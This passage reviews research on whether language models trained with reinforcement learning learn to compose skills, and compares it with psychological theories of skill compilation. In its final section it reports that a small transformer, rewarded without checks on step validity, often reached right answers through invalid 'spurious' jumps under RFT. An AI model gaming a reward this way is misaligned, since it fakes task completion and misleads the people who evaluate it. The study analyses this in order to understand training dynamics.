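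Suppose a ten-step task always passes through the same ten situations, and each made up a tenth of the practice. Then C is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and a model with an error rate of 1 percent fails at most 10 percent of the time. If one of the ten situations made up only a thousandth of the practice, C would be 1,000, and the formula would put the limit on failures above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

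C can never be smaller than the number of steps, so errors can add up even with perfectly matched practice. The paper proves this with an extreme case, a model that has to insert the numbers 1 to 20 into a list and always gets 20 wrong. It gets 95 percent of the single insertions right but never produces a correct list. The independence benchmark would have predicted a correct list 36 percent of the time.

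In a branching task, the model also has to decide which branch to work on next. Practice on single operations can't cover this decision, because it never comes up in a single operation. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and even perfect accuracy on each operation doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the whole task.

It is easier to show that a model with the whole also has the parts, because the first step of a sequence is itself a single operation. If a mistake in that step always ruins the final answer, a model that gets 80 percent of sequences right must get at least 80 percent of first steps right.

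The theorem is consistent with the experiments but doesn't fully explain them. A large C makes failure possible but doesn't predict it. The theorem also assumes that a step with the same input is no harder inside a longer problem than alone. That assumption excludes one of the most common failures in the string experiment, where the model handled one function and stopped.

### Wholes that need more than the listed parts

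Some composites require something that none of the practised parts supplies. *OMEGA*, which trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately and then tested them on problems that needed both, has a good example. One skill is finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and the other is finding the real roots of a polynomial. The combined problem asks for the greatest common divisor of

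f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The two polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that only applied its root-finding skill would get the real roots 1 for the first polynomial and 2 and −2 for the second, find none in common, and give the wrong answer. To solve the problem, it has to extend the idea of a common divisor from numbers to polynomials and then factor them without relying on real roots.

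RL on the two separate skills did not improve performance on this combination. Most of the other combinations improved by only around 6 points, even though RL had greatly improved some of the separate skills. For example, accuracy on a geometry task about rotating polygons rose nearly 70 points from 13 percent. The two most successful combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these combinations with a related one substantially reduced the gain, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed it.

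*OMEGA* uses problems designed so that a model can't solve them by applying one skill after the other. Its results are good evidence that practice on separate skills doesn't prepare a model for harder problems that build on those skills. They are weaker evidence about composition, since a model could be good at chaining known steps and still fail because the problem needs an extra step.

A robotics study found an even larger gap between parts and wholes. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each policy learned 15 basic tasks from human demonstrations. Some tasks taught a physical skill, such as pouring or stacking, and others taught the robot to follow an instruction about colour, size or number. The researchers then tested the policies on 12 tasks that combined these skills. The best policy,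 Pi0.5, scored 83.3 percent on the basic tasks and 15.8 percent on the combined tasks when it controlled a single-arm robot.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the score for the parts includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the score for the wholes counts only complete successes. With partial credit, the policy scored 30.4 percent on the wholes.

Some of the parts are also well below the average. Pi0.5 fully completed 94 percent of its attempts at the instruction tasks but only 46 percent at the physical ones. If a combined task needed one physical skill and two instruction skills at those average rates, the independence benchmark would be 0.46 × 0.94² = 41 percent. This estimate is rough because the combined tasks don't all have this mix. The gap between 41 and 16 percent still suggests a real loss from combining the skills, but a much smaller one than the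 drop from 83 to 16 percent implies. The researchers attribute 73.7 percent of the policy's failure on the wholes to composition. That is probably too high, because their calculation compares the whole with the average of its parts and ignores errors that add up over several steps.

The benchmark is also useful for judging improvements. Regmi, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TIMETHINK*, trained a language model to answer questions about time series, such as whether a signal is higher on average in its first half than in its second. They gave the model worked solutions to some types of composite question, and only rewards during RL for other types. RL raised the average score on the reward-only questions by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised scores on the parts by only 0.10. They argue that improvement on the parts could explain at most 0.10 of the gain on the composites, so the model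 must also have learned to combine them.

That argument doesn't hold if errors compound. Accuracy on the parts started at about 0.62. If it rises to 0.72 on each part, the chance of getting two parts right rises from 0.38 to 0.52, a gain of about 0.13. Higher accuracy on the parts could therefore explain most of the improvement. The operation that joins the facts, such as comparing two averages, is itself a skill, and RL may have improved it too.

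### When a cue is enough

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* describes models that were better at combining skills than they first appeared. The prompts used invented symbols, so the models had to learn the operations from examples. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, and a hash sign after them meant swapping their order, so "\* Rich Humble #" should become "Proud Poor". The researchers tested 12 openly available models on nine such combinations.

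Adding examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. Examples that showed the intermediate result didn't reliably help either. Given "\* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then only had to swap the words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again and wrote "Respect Grow".

The researchers next labelled every example with its place in the sequence. An example of swapping, for instance, had a blank for the first step and the swap as the second. The labels raised average accuracy in 11 of the 12 models, compared with unlabelled worked examples. In one 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, average accuracy rose from 60.7 to 75.1 percent.

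The labels changed only the prompt, so the models must already have been able to solve the additional problems. They lacked information about which example belonged to which step. Testers who tried only the first prompt would have underestimated what the models could do.

However, choosing the right skills and their order is part of a composite task, so a model that needs someone else to label the steps can't yet do the whole task unaided. Training might teach it to recognize the steps for itself. That would add a new capability if "capability" means what a model does without help, but not if it means what a model can do with the best possible prompt.

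A simple cue is a less likely explanation for the data-structure results, because those prompts already listed the operations in order and told the model to break the problem down step by step. But the successful training consisted of only 30 updates of 128 problems each. That is very little training for a model to learn an ability from nothing, so the untrained model could probably already do some of the composing.

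### When software does the joining

If a model can do the parts but can't join them, ordinary software may be able to. *When Skills Fail to Compose* used a simple version of this approach, making separate calls to the model, which turned almost constant failure into reliable success.

A few lines of code turned reliable parts into a reliable combination, but this doesn't show that having the parts already gives a model the whole, because the model could not do the whole task without the code. The code chose the order and passed on the result, two of the things the model would otherwise have had to do itself.

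A *harness* is the software that surrounds a language model and controls what each call to it contains. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that splits the document, sends the pieces to further language model calls, and combines the answers. If the task is to count certain entries in a long list, for example, separate calls can label short batches while the code adds up the totals. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call looks much like those for the shorter list.

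The researchers trained a model on short tasks, with and without this harness, and then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Without the harness, the model often earned higher rewards in training but improved less on the long tasks. With the harness, performance on the long tasks closely followed performance in training.

Even with the harness, the model still has to learn how to combine skills, because it must decide how to divide up the work. What it learned on the short tasks was only partly useful elsewhere. On eight harder benchmarks, most of which called for different ways of dividing the work, the same training raised the average score of Qwen3.8-27B, the stronger of the two models, by just 2.4 points.

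Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B on examples of how to divide up tasks like those in the benchmarks, producing RLM-27B. They chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5 percent of the time and the original model solved 57.7 percent of the time, and arranged them in random chains of four. A model had two attempts at each task and had to solve it to receive the next. The table shows the percentage of chains each model completed.

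| Model | Harness only | With a hint to hand over the remaining tasks | After training to hand them over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3 | 12.4 | 9.9 |
| RLM-27B | 55.2 | 47.2 | 77.5 |

If success on each task were independent, RLM-27B would have completed about 90 percent of the chains (0.975⁴), but it completed far fewer. That estimate is approximate, because the researchers picked tasks that the model had done well on, which probably inflated its single-task score, while the second attempts should have made the chains easier. The tasks were unrelated, and solving one only unlocked the next, so the chains tested whether the model could keep working well as the record of its earlier work grew, not whether it could use one result to produce another.

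The hint told the model to solve one task and then start a fresh copy of itself to do the rest, but this made the results worse. Training on examples of the same strategy raised RLM-27B's score by 22 points. After training on the same examples, the original model completed only half as many chains as before. The training helped only the model that could already do each task reliably.

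## Whether reinforcement learning can start composition from nothing or make it deeper

A model trained with RL learns only from attempts that earn a reward, so RL can't start composition from nothing. Researchers disagree about how little ability a model needs at the outset, and about whether RL can then teach it longer combinations than it has practised.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) gives the most negative answer, that RL "sharpens, doesn't deepen". Ma and Anand presented it as a poster at an ICML workshop and have not yet released the full paper or the code.

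The models are given pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and must write a program that performs it. The programs use a set of 119 operations, such as mirroring, rotating and recolouring. The models aren't told which operations to use, so this is searched composition. A program counts as correct only if it also works on unseen grids, and the main measure is pass@64. Before fine-tuning, the models solved none of the problems.

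### Composites that a shorter program can replace

Ma and Anand call a program *reducible* if a shorter program gives the same result, and *irreducible* if none does. For example, mirroring a grid from top to bottom and then from left to right is reducible, because it is the same as rotating the grid by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in the set.

They apply this idea at two levels, which the functions compress and duplicate can illustrate. The composition compress(duplicate(x)) is structurally reducible because it always equals compress(x), while duplicate(compress(x)) is structurally irreducible if these are the only two functions available.

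The examples in a prompt can still fail to show that both functions are needed. Suppose a model must infer the rule from a single example, in which "cat" becomes "ccaatt". Compress has no effect on "cat", so duplicate alone explains the example, and the problem is observationally reducible. Adding a second example, in which "tihess" becomes "ttiihheess", rules out duplicate alone, which would give "ttiihheessss".

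Ma and Anand checked the first level by comparing each program's output with the outputs of tens of thousands of shorter programs. For the second level, they chose example grids that no shorter program could explain. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different kinds of worked examples and tested it on new two-operation problems. The table shows pass@64.

| Two-operation programs in training | Examples chosen to rule out shorter programs | Ordinary examples |
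|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Ma and Anand conclude that a model learns to compose only if both the programs and the examples in its data are irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a model trained on irreducible programs with ordinary examples still reached 6.9 percent. But the model learned almost nothing from reducible programs, however carefully the researchers chose the examples.

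With 250 irreducible examples, the score rose to 33.6 percent. It stayed between 0 and 2.2 percent with random two-operation programs, or with 1,000 single-operation examples instead of 550. The successes with irreducible examples covered 139 different pairs of operations, so the model had not just memorized a few pairs. Kong and colleagues also found that imitating solutions to composites prepared a model for unfamiliar problems better than imitating single functions did, even when the unfamiliar problems had only one function.

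A small share of reducible examples, meaning those with a shorter solution, did limited harm. Ma and Anand varied this share while keeping the total at 100 examples. The score was 14.7 percent when 16 percent of the examples were reducible and 3.6 percent when 77 percent were. When an experiment fails to teach composition, the cause may therefore be the training problems rather than the training method.

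### RL on programs the model has to find

Ma and Anand first applied GRPO to a model that had seen only single operations, and it still scored 0 percent at depth two. The poster doesn't specify which problems GRPO used. If they were single operations, the result matches Yuan and colleagues' finding that RL on single functions doesn't teach a model to combine them. If they had two operations, the model would almost never have received a reward. Either way, the result doesn't show what RL can do with a model that occasionally succeeds.

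They also applied GRPO to a model that had learned from irreducible pairs. This raised pass@64 by 2.1 points. The gain was largest at around 16 to 32 attempts and disappeared at 256 and above, the pattern Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Scores at depths three and four stayed flat with both GRPO and PPO, the older RL method GRPO is based on.

Worked examples did better at depth three, as this table of pass@64 shows.

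| Depth of test problems | No three-operation examples in fine-tuning | 250 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20.4% | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Three | 1.0% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Four | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The three-operation examples helped much more with shorter programs than with longer ones. Ma and Anand infer that a model needs worked examples at each depth it is meant to reach, and that RL can't replace them.

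The second half of that inference is less certain. Each test had 500 problems, so a score of 1.0 percent means the model solved five of them, with 64 attempts at each problem. If RL training used problems that hard, the model had almost no rewards to learn from. If it used only pairs, the result shows that better performance on pairs didn't carry over to longer programs.

### Chains of algebra problems

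*Select and Improve* reports that RL can make composition deeper. Its problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around at 11, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol. In one two-part chain, multiplying an unknown number by 5 gives 5, so the number is 1. In the second part, adding that answer to another unknown gives 1, so the second unknown is 0.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to imitate worked solutions, one on single problems only and the other on two-part chains as well. They then trained both with RL on chains of three to five parts. The version trained on two-part chains improved substantially, while the other didn't improve at all.

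The paper concludes that RL "does not learn composition from scratch". However, the unsuccessful version had to go straight from single problems to chains of at least three parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RL would have failed on two-part chains.

The unsuccessful version had also already composed a good deal. One of the paper's single problems starts with 7, adds 3, adds 10 and multiplies by 4, with each step using the previous result. If each arithmetic step is a primitive, this is a composite of depth three, and both versions had practised up to depth five. The unsuccessful version lacked practice only in carrying an answer from one problem to the next.

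RL also increased depth in this finer sense, but only when the training problems were harder than the ones the model had already learned. In a related experiment, a model learned to find an unknown number by undoing the steps in reverse order, on problems with two to five steps. It then solved 38.9 percent of problems with six to nine steps. RL on these longer problems raised the score to 96.0 percent, but RL on more problems with two to five steps lowered it to 25.6 percent.

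RL didn't give the model a method it had never seen. This model could have solved problems that asked for the result of six to nine steps by working forwards from the starting number, but it had learned only to work backwards. It scored 11.9 percent on them before RL and 11.6 percent after.

### Joining ordinary mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, built composite problems from existing mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. They call this answer X, define Y as 6 less than X, and replace a 1 in a second problem with Y. The model then has to solve the first problem to get the value of Y it needs for the second.

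They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on either the original problems or linked pairs, then tested the models on chains of three problems. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | RL on original problems | RL on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

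Both columns show models after RL, so the difference comes from what they practised. As in the string experiment, training on pairs prepared models for chains of three better than training on the original single problems. But the models trained on single problems already solved at least 40 percent of the chains, so RL on pairs strengthened composition rather than starting it. Some of the difference may also come from the unusual wording of the linked problems, which only the models trained on pairs had practised.

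The links between problems do seem to have mattered. Only 0.43 percent of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong value for the first problem, so the model could rarely skip a step. They also compared 4-billion-parameter models on six standard benchmarks. Models trained on linked pairs averaged 30.3 percent, while those trained on prompts that placed two separate problems side by side averaged 24.8 percent. Training on prompts that supplied the first answer gave 28.0 percent, about the same as training on the original problems.

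Training on longer chains helped mainly when it came after training on shorter ones. A model trained only on chains of three problems averaged 29.8 percent on the same benchmarks, slightly less than one trained on pairs. A model trained on single problems, then pairs, then chains of three reached 36.4 percent, although the extra training may account for part of that gain.

### Longer solutions and new shapes

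Park and colleagues separate two kinds of progress that studies of depth often combine. In their terms, length generalization means solving larger problems, and compositional generalization means arranging familiar operations in a new way without making the problem larger.

Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved 75 percent of puzzles with five numbers and 45 percent of those with six, within 32 attempts per puzzle.

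To test whether a model could produce new arrangements, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. These were the patterns that the base models almost never found when a puzzle required them. After RL on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the missing patterns, the three-number one first.

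The shape of a solution also affected how hard it was to learn. Both (A − B/C)/D and A/(B − C/D) use three operations, each depending on the one before. In the first, the model writes the complicated part before the final division. In the second, which Park and colleagues call *right-heavy*, it has to commit to dividing A before it has written the divisor. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an answer with division as the final operation, it was right 77 percent of the time for the first shape and 61 percent for the right-heavy one. For balanced solutions such as (A + B)/(C − D), it was right 88 percent of the time.

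Park and colleagues describe this need to plan ahead as a "fundamental barrier", but their larger models had much less trouble with it. At 7 billion parameters, the figures for division were 83 percent and 80 percent, and when subtraction was the final operation, the models did slightly better on the right-heavy shape. Balanced solutions remained the easiest for both operations. The difficulty of a composite therefore depends on more than the number of operations, even when the operations are the same.

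### When RL starts too far ahead

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested a much larger jump in depth. They trained a small network from scratch on string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, so they knew everything it had been trained on. The training data had 200,000 problems with one function and 200,000 with two, which covered every ordered pair of the 21 functions.

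They then applied RL to chains of five functions, using only problems in which every function affected the final answer. Although the model had already practiced on every possible pair of functions, it never produced a correct solution during this training, even with twice the original sampling budget, so it never received a reward.

Shin and colleagues got RL started without using correct solutions from an outside source. They had the model apply one function at a time, used software to feed each result into the next step, and joined the results into a worked solution for the whole chain of functions. Only 77 percent of these solutions were correct, but after briefly training to imitate them, the model began to earn rewards, and RL then improved it steadily.

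The same preparation made less difference on Python programs that combined three functions, because RL could already make progress there without it. The model reached 55.6 percent on half the budget with preparation, compared with 54.3 percent on the full budget without it.

Imitation of this kind can also increase depth without RL. In another experiment, a model that knew 119 text-processing commands learned to join them into sequences of two to four from solutions that software had assembled out of the model's own answers. It also improved on sequences of five and six. But its average accuracy on sequences of two to six was 88 percent when every command had appeared in the training sequences, 73 percent when one had not, and 46 percent when none had. Its ability to combine commands it already knew therefore depended partly on which ones it had practised combining.

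### Comparing the studies

The table compares these experiments with those by Yuan and colleagues and by Qu. "Success before RL" means success on the kind of composite that each experiment studies.

| Experiment | Stated or searched | Composites practised before RL | Success before RL | Depth gained through RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Anand, single operations | Searched | None | None or almost none | None |
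| Ma and Anand, irreducible pairs | Searched | Pairs | About 20% at depth two and 1% at depth three, in 64 attempts | None |
| *Select and Improve*, single problems | Stated | Steps within a problem, but no linked problems | Unclear | None |
| *Select and Improve*, two-part chains | Stated | Two-part chains | Above zero, since RL worked | From two parts to between three and five |
| Shin and colleagues, strings | Stated | Pairs | None seen at depth five | None without preparation |
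| Xu and colleagues | Stated links between problems that may need a search | Unknown | Probably well above zero | Better at depth three after training on pairs |
| Park and colleagues | Searched | Unknown | Very rare for the missing patterns | From four numbers to five and six, plus new shapes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Stated | None during fine-tuning | Some at depth two, about 5% at depth three | Better at depths three and four after training on pairs |
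| Qu, both operations | Stated | None during fine-tuning | Six training problems for Gemma | Chains of two to four steps for Gemma, none for the Qwen models |

RL failed on some chains in *Select and Improve* and in Shin and colleagues' experiment even though the prompt stated the plan, and it succeeded on Countdown, where the model has to search for one. So stating the plan in the prompt doesn't explain why RL succeeds on some tasks and fails on others.

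Earlier practice with composites is a better guide to whether RL will teach composition, but there are exceptions in both directions. Yuan and colleagues' model and Qu's Gemma had no such practice during fine-tuning, and RL still taught them to compose. Shin and colleagues' model had practised every pair but made no progress on chains of five. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, by contrast, a model trained on chains of simple symbol replacements learned to solve new problems through RL.

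The explanation that best fits the results is whether a model occasionally solved its training problems, though this is partly true by definition. The size of the jump in chain length helps explain which models did. The successful run in *Select and Improve* went from two-part chains to a mixture that included three-part ones, which could provide the first rewards. Yuan and colleagues went from single functions to pairs. The runs that failed on stated chains mostly made larger jumps, from single problems to at least three parts or from pairs to chains of five. Qu's Qwen models are an exception, since their training problems started at two steps.

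This probably explains much of the conflict between *Select and Improve* and the study by Yuan and colleagues. Running RL on two-part chains, starting from the version trained only on single problems, would test the explanation. If RL still failed, the two studies would disagree directly, although their models differed in size (1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters).

The conflict between Ma and Anand's result and that of Yuan and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both applied RL to models that could already solve some composites of depth two, but only Yuan and colleagues saw a clear gain at depth three. The abstract of *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* contrasts its result with earlier work on "simpler nested function execution". The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation, because a third function adds only one more step when the prompt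 names the functions, whereas a third operation multiplies the number of possible chains by up to 119 when the model has to find the program. Researchers could check this by naming the operations in Ma and Anand's prompts and repeating the RL.

The two models had also learned pairs differently. Ma and Anand's model first imitated worked solutions, while Yuan and colleagues' model learned pairs through RL. In both studies, models that learned pairs by imitation did poorly at depth three, scoring 1.0 percent within 64 attempts in one study and at most 2.6 percent on single attempts in the other. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason. The mistakes of models trained by imitation contained more of the common three-token sequences from their training data than the mistakes of models trained with GRPO did, as if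 the imitation-trained models were falling back on familiar fragments. But Ma and Anand applied RL after imitation and still saw no gain at depth three, so this explains their result only if RL failed to undo the habit.

Ma and Anand's results still conflict with those of Park and colleagues, because both tasks require a search and both models had some early success. The number of possible solutions doesn't clearly account for the difference. Going from four numbers to five in Countdown multiplies the possible expressions by 56, from 7,680 to 430,080, while adding a grid operation multiplies the possible programs by at most about twice that factor. Countdown may be easier to extend because it has only four operations and a model can check a sum and try again within the same answer. To check a grid program, the model would have to work out its effect on every cell without running it. Letting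 the model run its programs before answering would show how much of the difference comes from checking.

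## How people compile known steps into single skills, and a parallel in trained models

Yuan and colleagues defend their definition of a new skill by citing the psychologist John Anderson, whose theory describes how steps that a person repeats together become a single step. Some trained models also undergo this change. But a model that works out duplicate(compress(x)) by writing down one result and then the next still takes two steps, however reliable it becomes.

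### Merging rules and building in facts

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a skill as a set of rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". A beginner knows only facts about the skill and has to recall each one and work out what to do with it. Practice turns the facts into rules that the learner can apply directly. Anderson calls this *knowledge compilation* and divides it into two processes, composition and proceduralization.

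His example is dialling a familiar telephone number. Two general rules are enough to dial any number from memory:

1. If the goal is to dial a number, dial its first digit.
2. If you have just dialled a digit, dial the one that follows it in the number.

Suppose Mary's number is 432-2815. Dialling it takes one use of the first rule and six of the second, and the caller has to keep the number in mind throughout.

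*Composition* merges rules that fire in sequence. Here it produces a rule that dials the first two digits of any phone number. *Proceduralization* then builds the remembered digits into the rule, which becomes "if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 4 and then 3", so the caller no longer has to recall them. After more rounds of both processes, a single rule dials all seven digits. If every repetition merged neighbouring rules in pairs, the seven steps would become four, then two, then one, although Anderson allows for a slower rate.

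Anderson proposes that people merge neighbouring steps only when they serve a common goal. Without this restriction, a child who heard the teacher's footsteps partway through an addition would make them part of the rule for adding.

Anderson's evidence includes what one student said aloud while learning to prove that two triangles are congruent. The first time the student needed the rule about two sides and the angle between them, he reread it, matched its parts to the diagram one by one, and repeatedly lost track of what he had worked out. A few problems later, he recognized almost at once that the rule applied. One student's commentary can't establish a general theory, but it shows the kind of change Anderson wanted to explain.

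### Chunks and the power law of practice

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a similar theory in 1981, in which people store familiar patterns as units called *chunks* and build larger chunks out of smaller ones. According to the theory, handling one large chunk takes less time than handling its parts separately. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) summarizes the theory and tests it with a computer model.

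They wanted to explain the *power law of practice*, a regularity that psychologists have found in many tasks:

T = B × N^(−α),

where T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time it took on the first, and α sets how quickly practice helps. If the first attempt takes 10 seconds and α is 0.3, the tenth takes about 5 seconds, the hundredth 2.5 and the thousandth 1.25. Each halving of the time needs ten times as much practice as the one before.

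Chunking predicts this kind of slowdown because large patterns recur less often than small ones. Rosenbloom and Newell modelled an experiment in which some of ten lights came on and a person had to press the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and any particular pair of lights is on together in about a quarter of them, so a chunk for that pair is useful almost immediately. A chunk for one whole pattern is useful only once in 1,023 trials on average.

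In their model, each trial took 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every chunk. Five lit lights would take 168 cycles if the model handled them one at a time, and 44 if it had a single chunk for all five. Over 72,633 simulated trials, response times followed a power law, as they had for people in the original experiment. However, the researchers had to set the speed of learning by hand. If the model had formed a chunk at every opportunity, it would have mastered the whole task within about four passes through the patterns, so they set the chance of forming one to 1 percent at each opportunity.

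The model also began with a method that gave the right response to every pattern of lights. Chunking made it faster but didn't increase the number of patterns it could handle.

Chess offers a hint that chunks can do more than save time. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at a chess position for five seconds and then reconstruct it from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first try, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. (Later experiments found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

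Chase and Simon infer that the master had no better memory than anyone else. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, and a master's chunk is a familiar group of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces at a glance. They also cite Adriaan de Groot's earlier finding that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players but are better at thinking of the right ones. If chunks explain this too, they make some moves easier to find as well as faster to evaluate. The memory experiment, which had three players, can't show whether chunks have this effect.

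### What changes when a skill is compiled

Anderson claims little novelty for compiled rules, writing that they "really do not change the behavior of the system" except by altering which rule takes precedence over another. A caller with the single rule for Mary's number dials the same seven digits as before, but faster and with less to remember. The spare memory may let the caller do something else at the same time.

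Because of the exception about precedence, a compiled rule can misfire where the separate steps would not. Abraham Luchins showed how in 1942 by asking people to measure out water using three jars. In a typical problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

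After practising that method on several problems, people received one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. People often used the long method anyway, an effect Luchins called *Einstellung*, or mental set. His series also included a problem that only a short method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer.

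On Anderson's account, recent practice has merged the steps of the long method into one strong rule, which people apply instead of the rule for the short method. He argues that strengthening individual steps would explain the effect less well, because people fixate on a particular sequence and overlook even other ways of subtracting. Half a dozen problems can produce a strong mental set, whereas some other effects of compilation take hundreds of trials. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that further practice with the long method made later performance worse. Winter and Ohlsson, in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, found that the effect was related to how specific a person's strategy was.

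Merging steps can also remove useful checks. Someone following instructions one at a time can stop before pulling a lever to ask whether it is safe, but may have no chance to do so once pulling it is part of a single practised movement. Anderson suggests that people compile skills gradually so that they can still notice a missing check while partly working step by step.

A compiled skill also transfers differently to other tasks. The two general dialling rules work for any number, but the compiled rule works only for Mary's. In *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill*, Singley and Anderson (1989) treat such rules as the elements two skills can share, so that learning one skill helps with another to the extent that both use the same rules.

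They had already tested the idea in 1985 on people switching between text editors. Some editors worked on one line at a time and another on a whole screen. Taatgen (2013) reports in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* that transfer between the two types was 62 percent, while the overlap in rules predicted only 33 percent. Taatgen argues that the rules were too large a unit. He breaks them into much smaller operations, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information. Learners combine these operations into larger units. Some of these units don't depend on the subject matter, so practice on one task can produce a unit that is useful in a very different one. For example, adding columns of digits and working through a list could share the steps for moving to the next item.

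The theory fits the text-editor results better than Singley and Anderson's version did. Its most ambitious application is to *far transfer*, where two tasks have nothing obvious in common, but experiments on far transfer conflict. Some researchers found that training working memory improved scores on reasoning tests, while several attempts to replicate one prominent result failed. If models learn shared units like these, the units might explain why practice with string functions helped Yuan and colleagues' model with Countdown. Both tasks require the model to keep one result and use it in the next operation.

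### A model that merges its own steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something close to Anderson's composition in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained it from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew everything in its training data.

The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more strings. For example, *a* can become "qs", *q* can become "nd" and *s* can become "iq". A contraction does the reverse. No two rules share a string, so "nd" can only contract to *q*. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions, each written out in full.

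In the second stage, it received a word made by repeatedly expanding one letter and had to contract it back. It could solve "ndiq" in three steps, going to "qiq", then "qs", then *a*. The researchers could check every step against the rules and sort any that was not a single contraction into one of three types:

- A *macro contraction* merges steps that depend on one another, such as going straight from "qiq" to *a*.
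- A *parallel contraction* makes independent changes at the same time, such as going from "ndiq" to "qs".
- A *spurious contraction* is anything the rules don't justify, such as going from "ndiq" to *t*.

The model earned a reward if it ended on the right letter and each step started from the previous step's result. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps followed the rules, so the model could earn it with an invalid jump to the right letter.

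Each answer could contain at most 256 tokens. A solution by single contractions fits within that limit at level 1, but is one contraction too long at level 2 and four too long at level 5. The table shows how many of the 16 test problems at each level the model solved before the second stage of training.

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
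| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abdulsalam and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on levels 1 to 3. It learned to solve problems at all five levels within 16 attempts, including the two levels left out of this training, where the base model had scored zero. RFT improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and the gap between the two methods was largest on the hardest problems. With only 16 problems per level, the test could have missed very rare successes, but there is a large difference between no successes in 1,024 attempts and reliable success in 16.

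Early in GRPO training, the model's successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and had overtaken single contractions by about 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later. The model discovered new macros fastest at around 10,000 iterations, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing earlier ones. With RFT, the model discovered fewer macros and reused them less.

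### Why GRPO drops invalid shortcuts that RFT copies

The RFT model took many steps that weren't single contractions, but a large share of them were spurious. The GRPO model took fewer spurious steps and produced more valid macros.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at a group of answers to the same problem. Suppose the group has G answers, of which n are correct, and some feature appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Leaving aside some details of the method, GRPO makes the feature more or less common according to the sign of

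k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

This is the feature's frequency among correct answers minus its frequency among wrong ones. The experiments used groups of four answers. Suppose two are correct and two are wrong. One correct answer contains a valid macro, and the other contains a spurious jump that also appears in both wrong answers. The macro gets 1/2 − 0 = +0.5, so GRPO reinforces it, while the jump gets 1/2 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO suppresses it.

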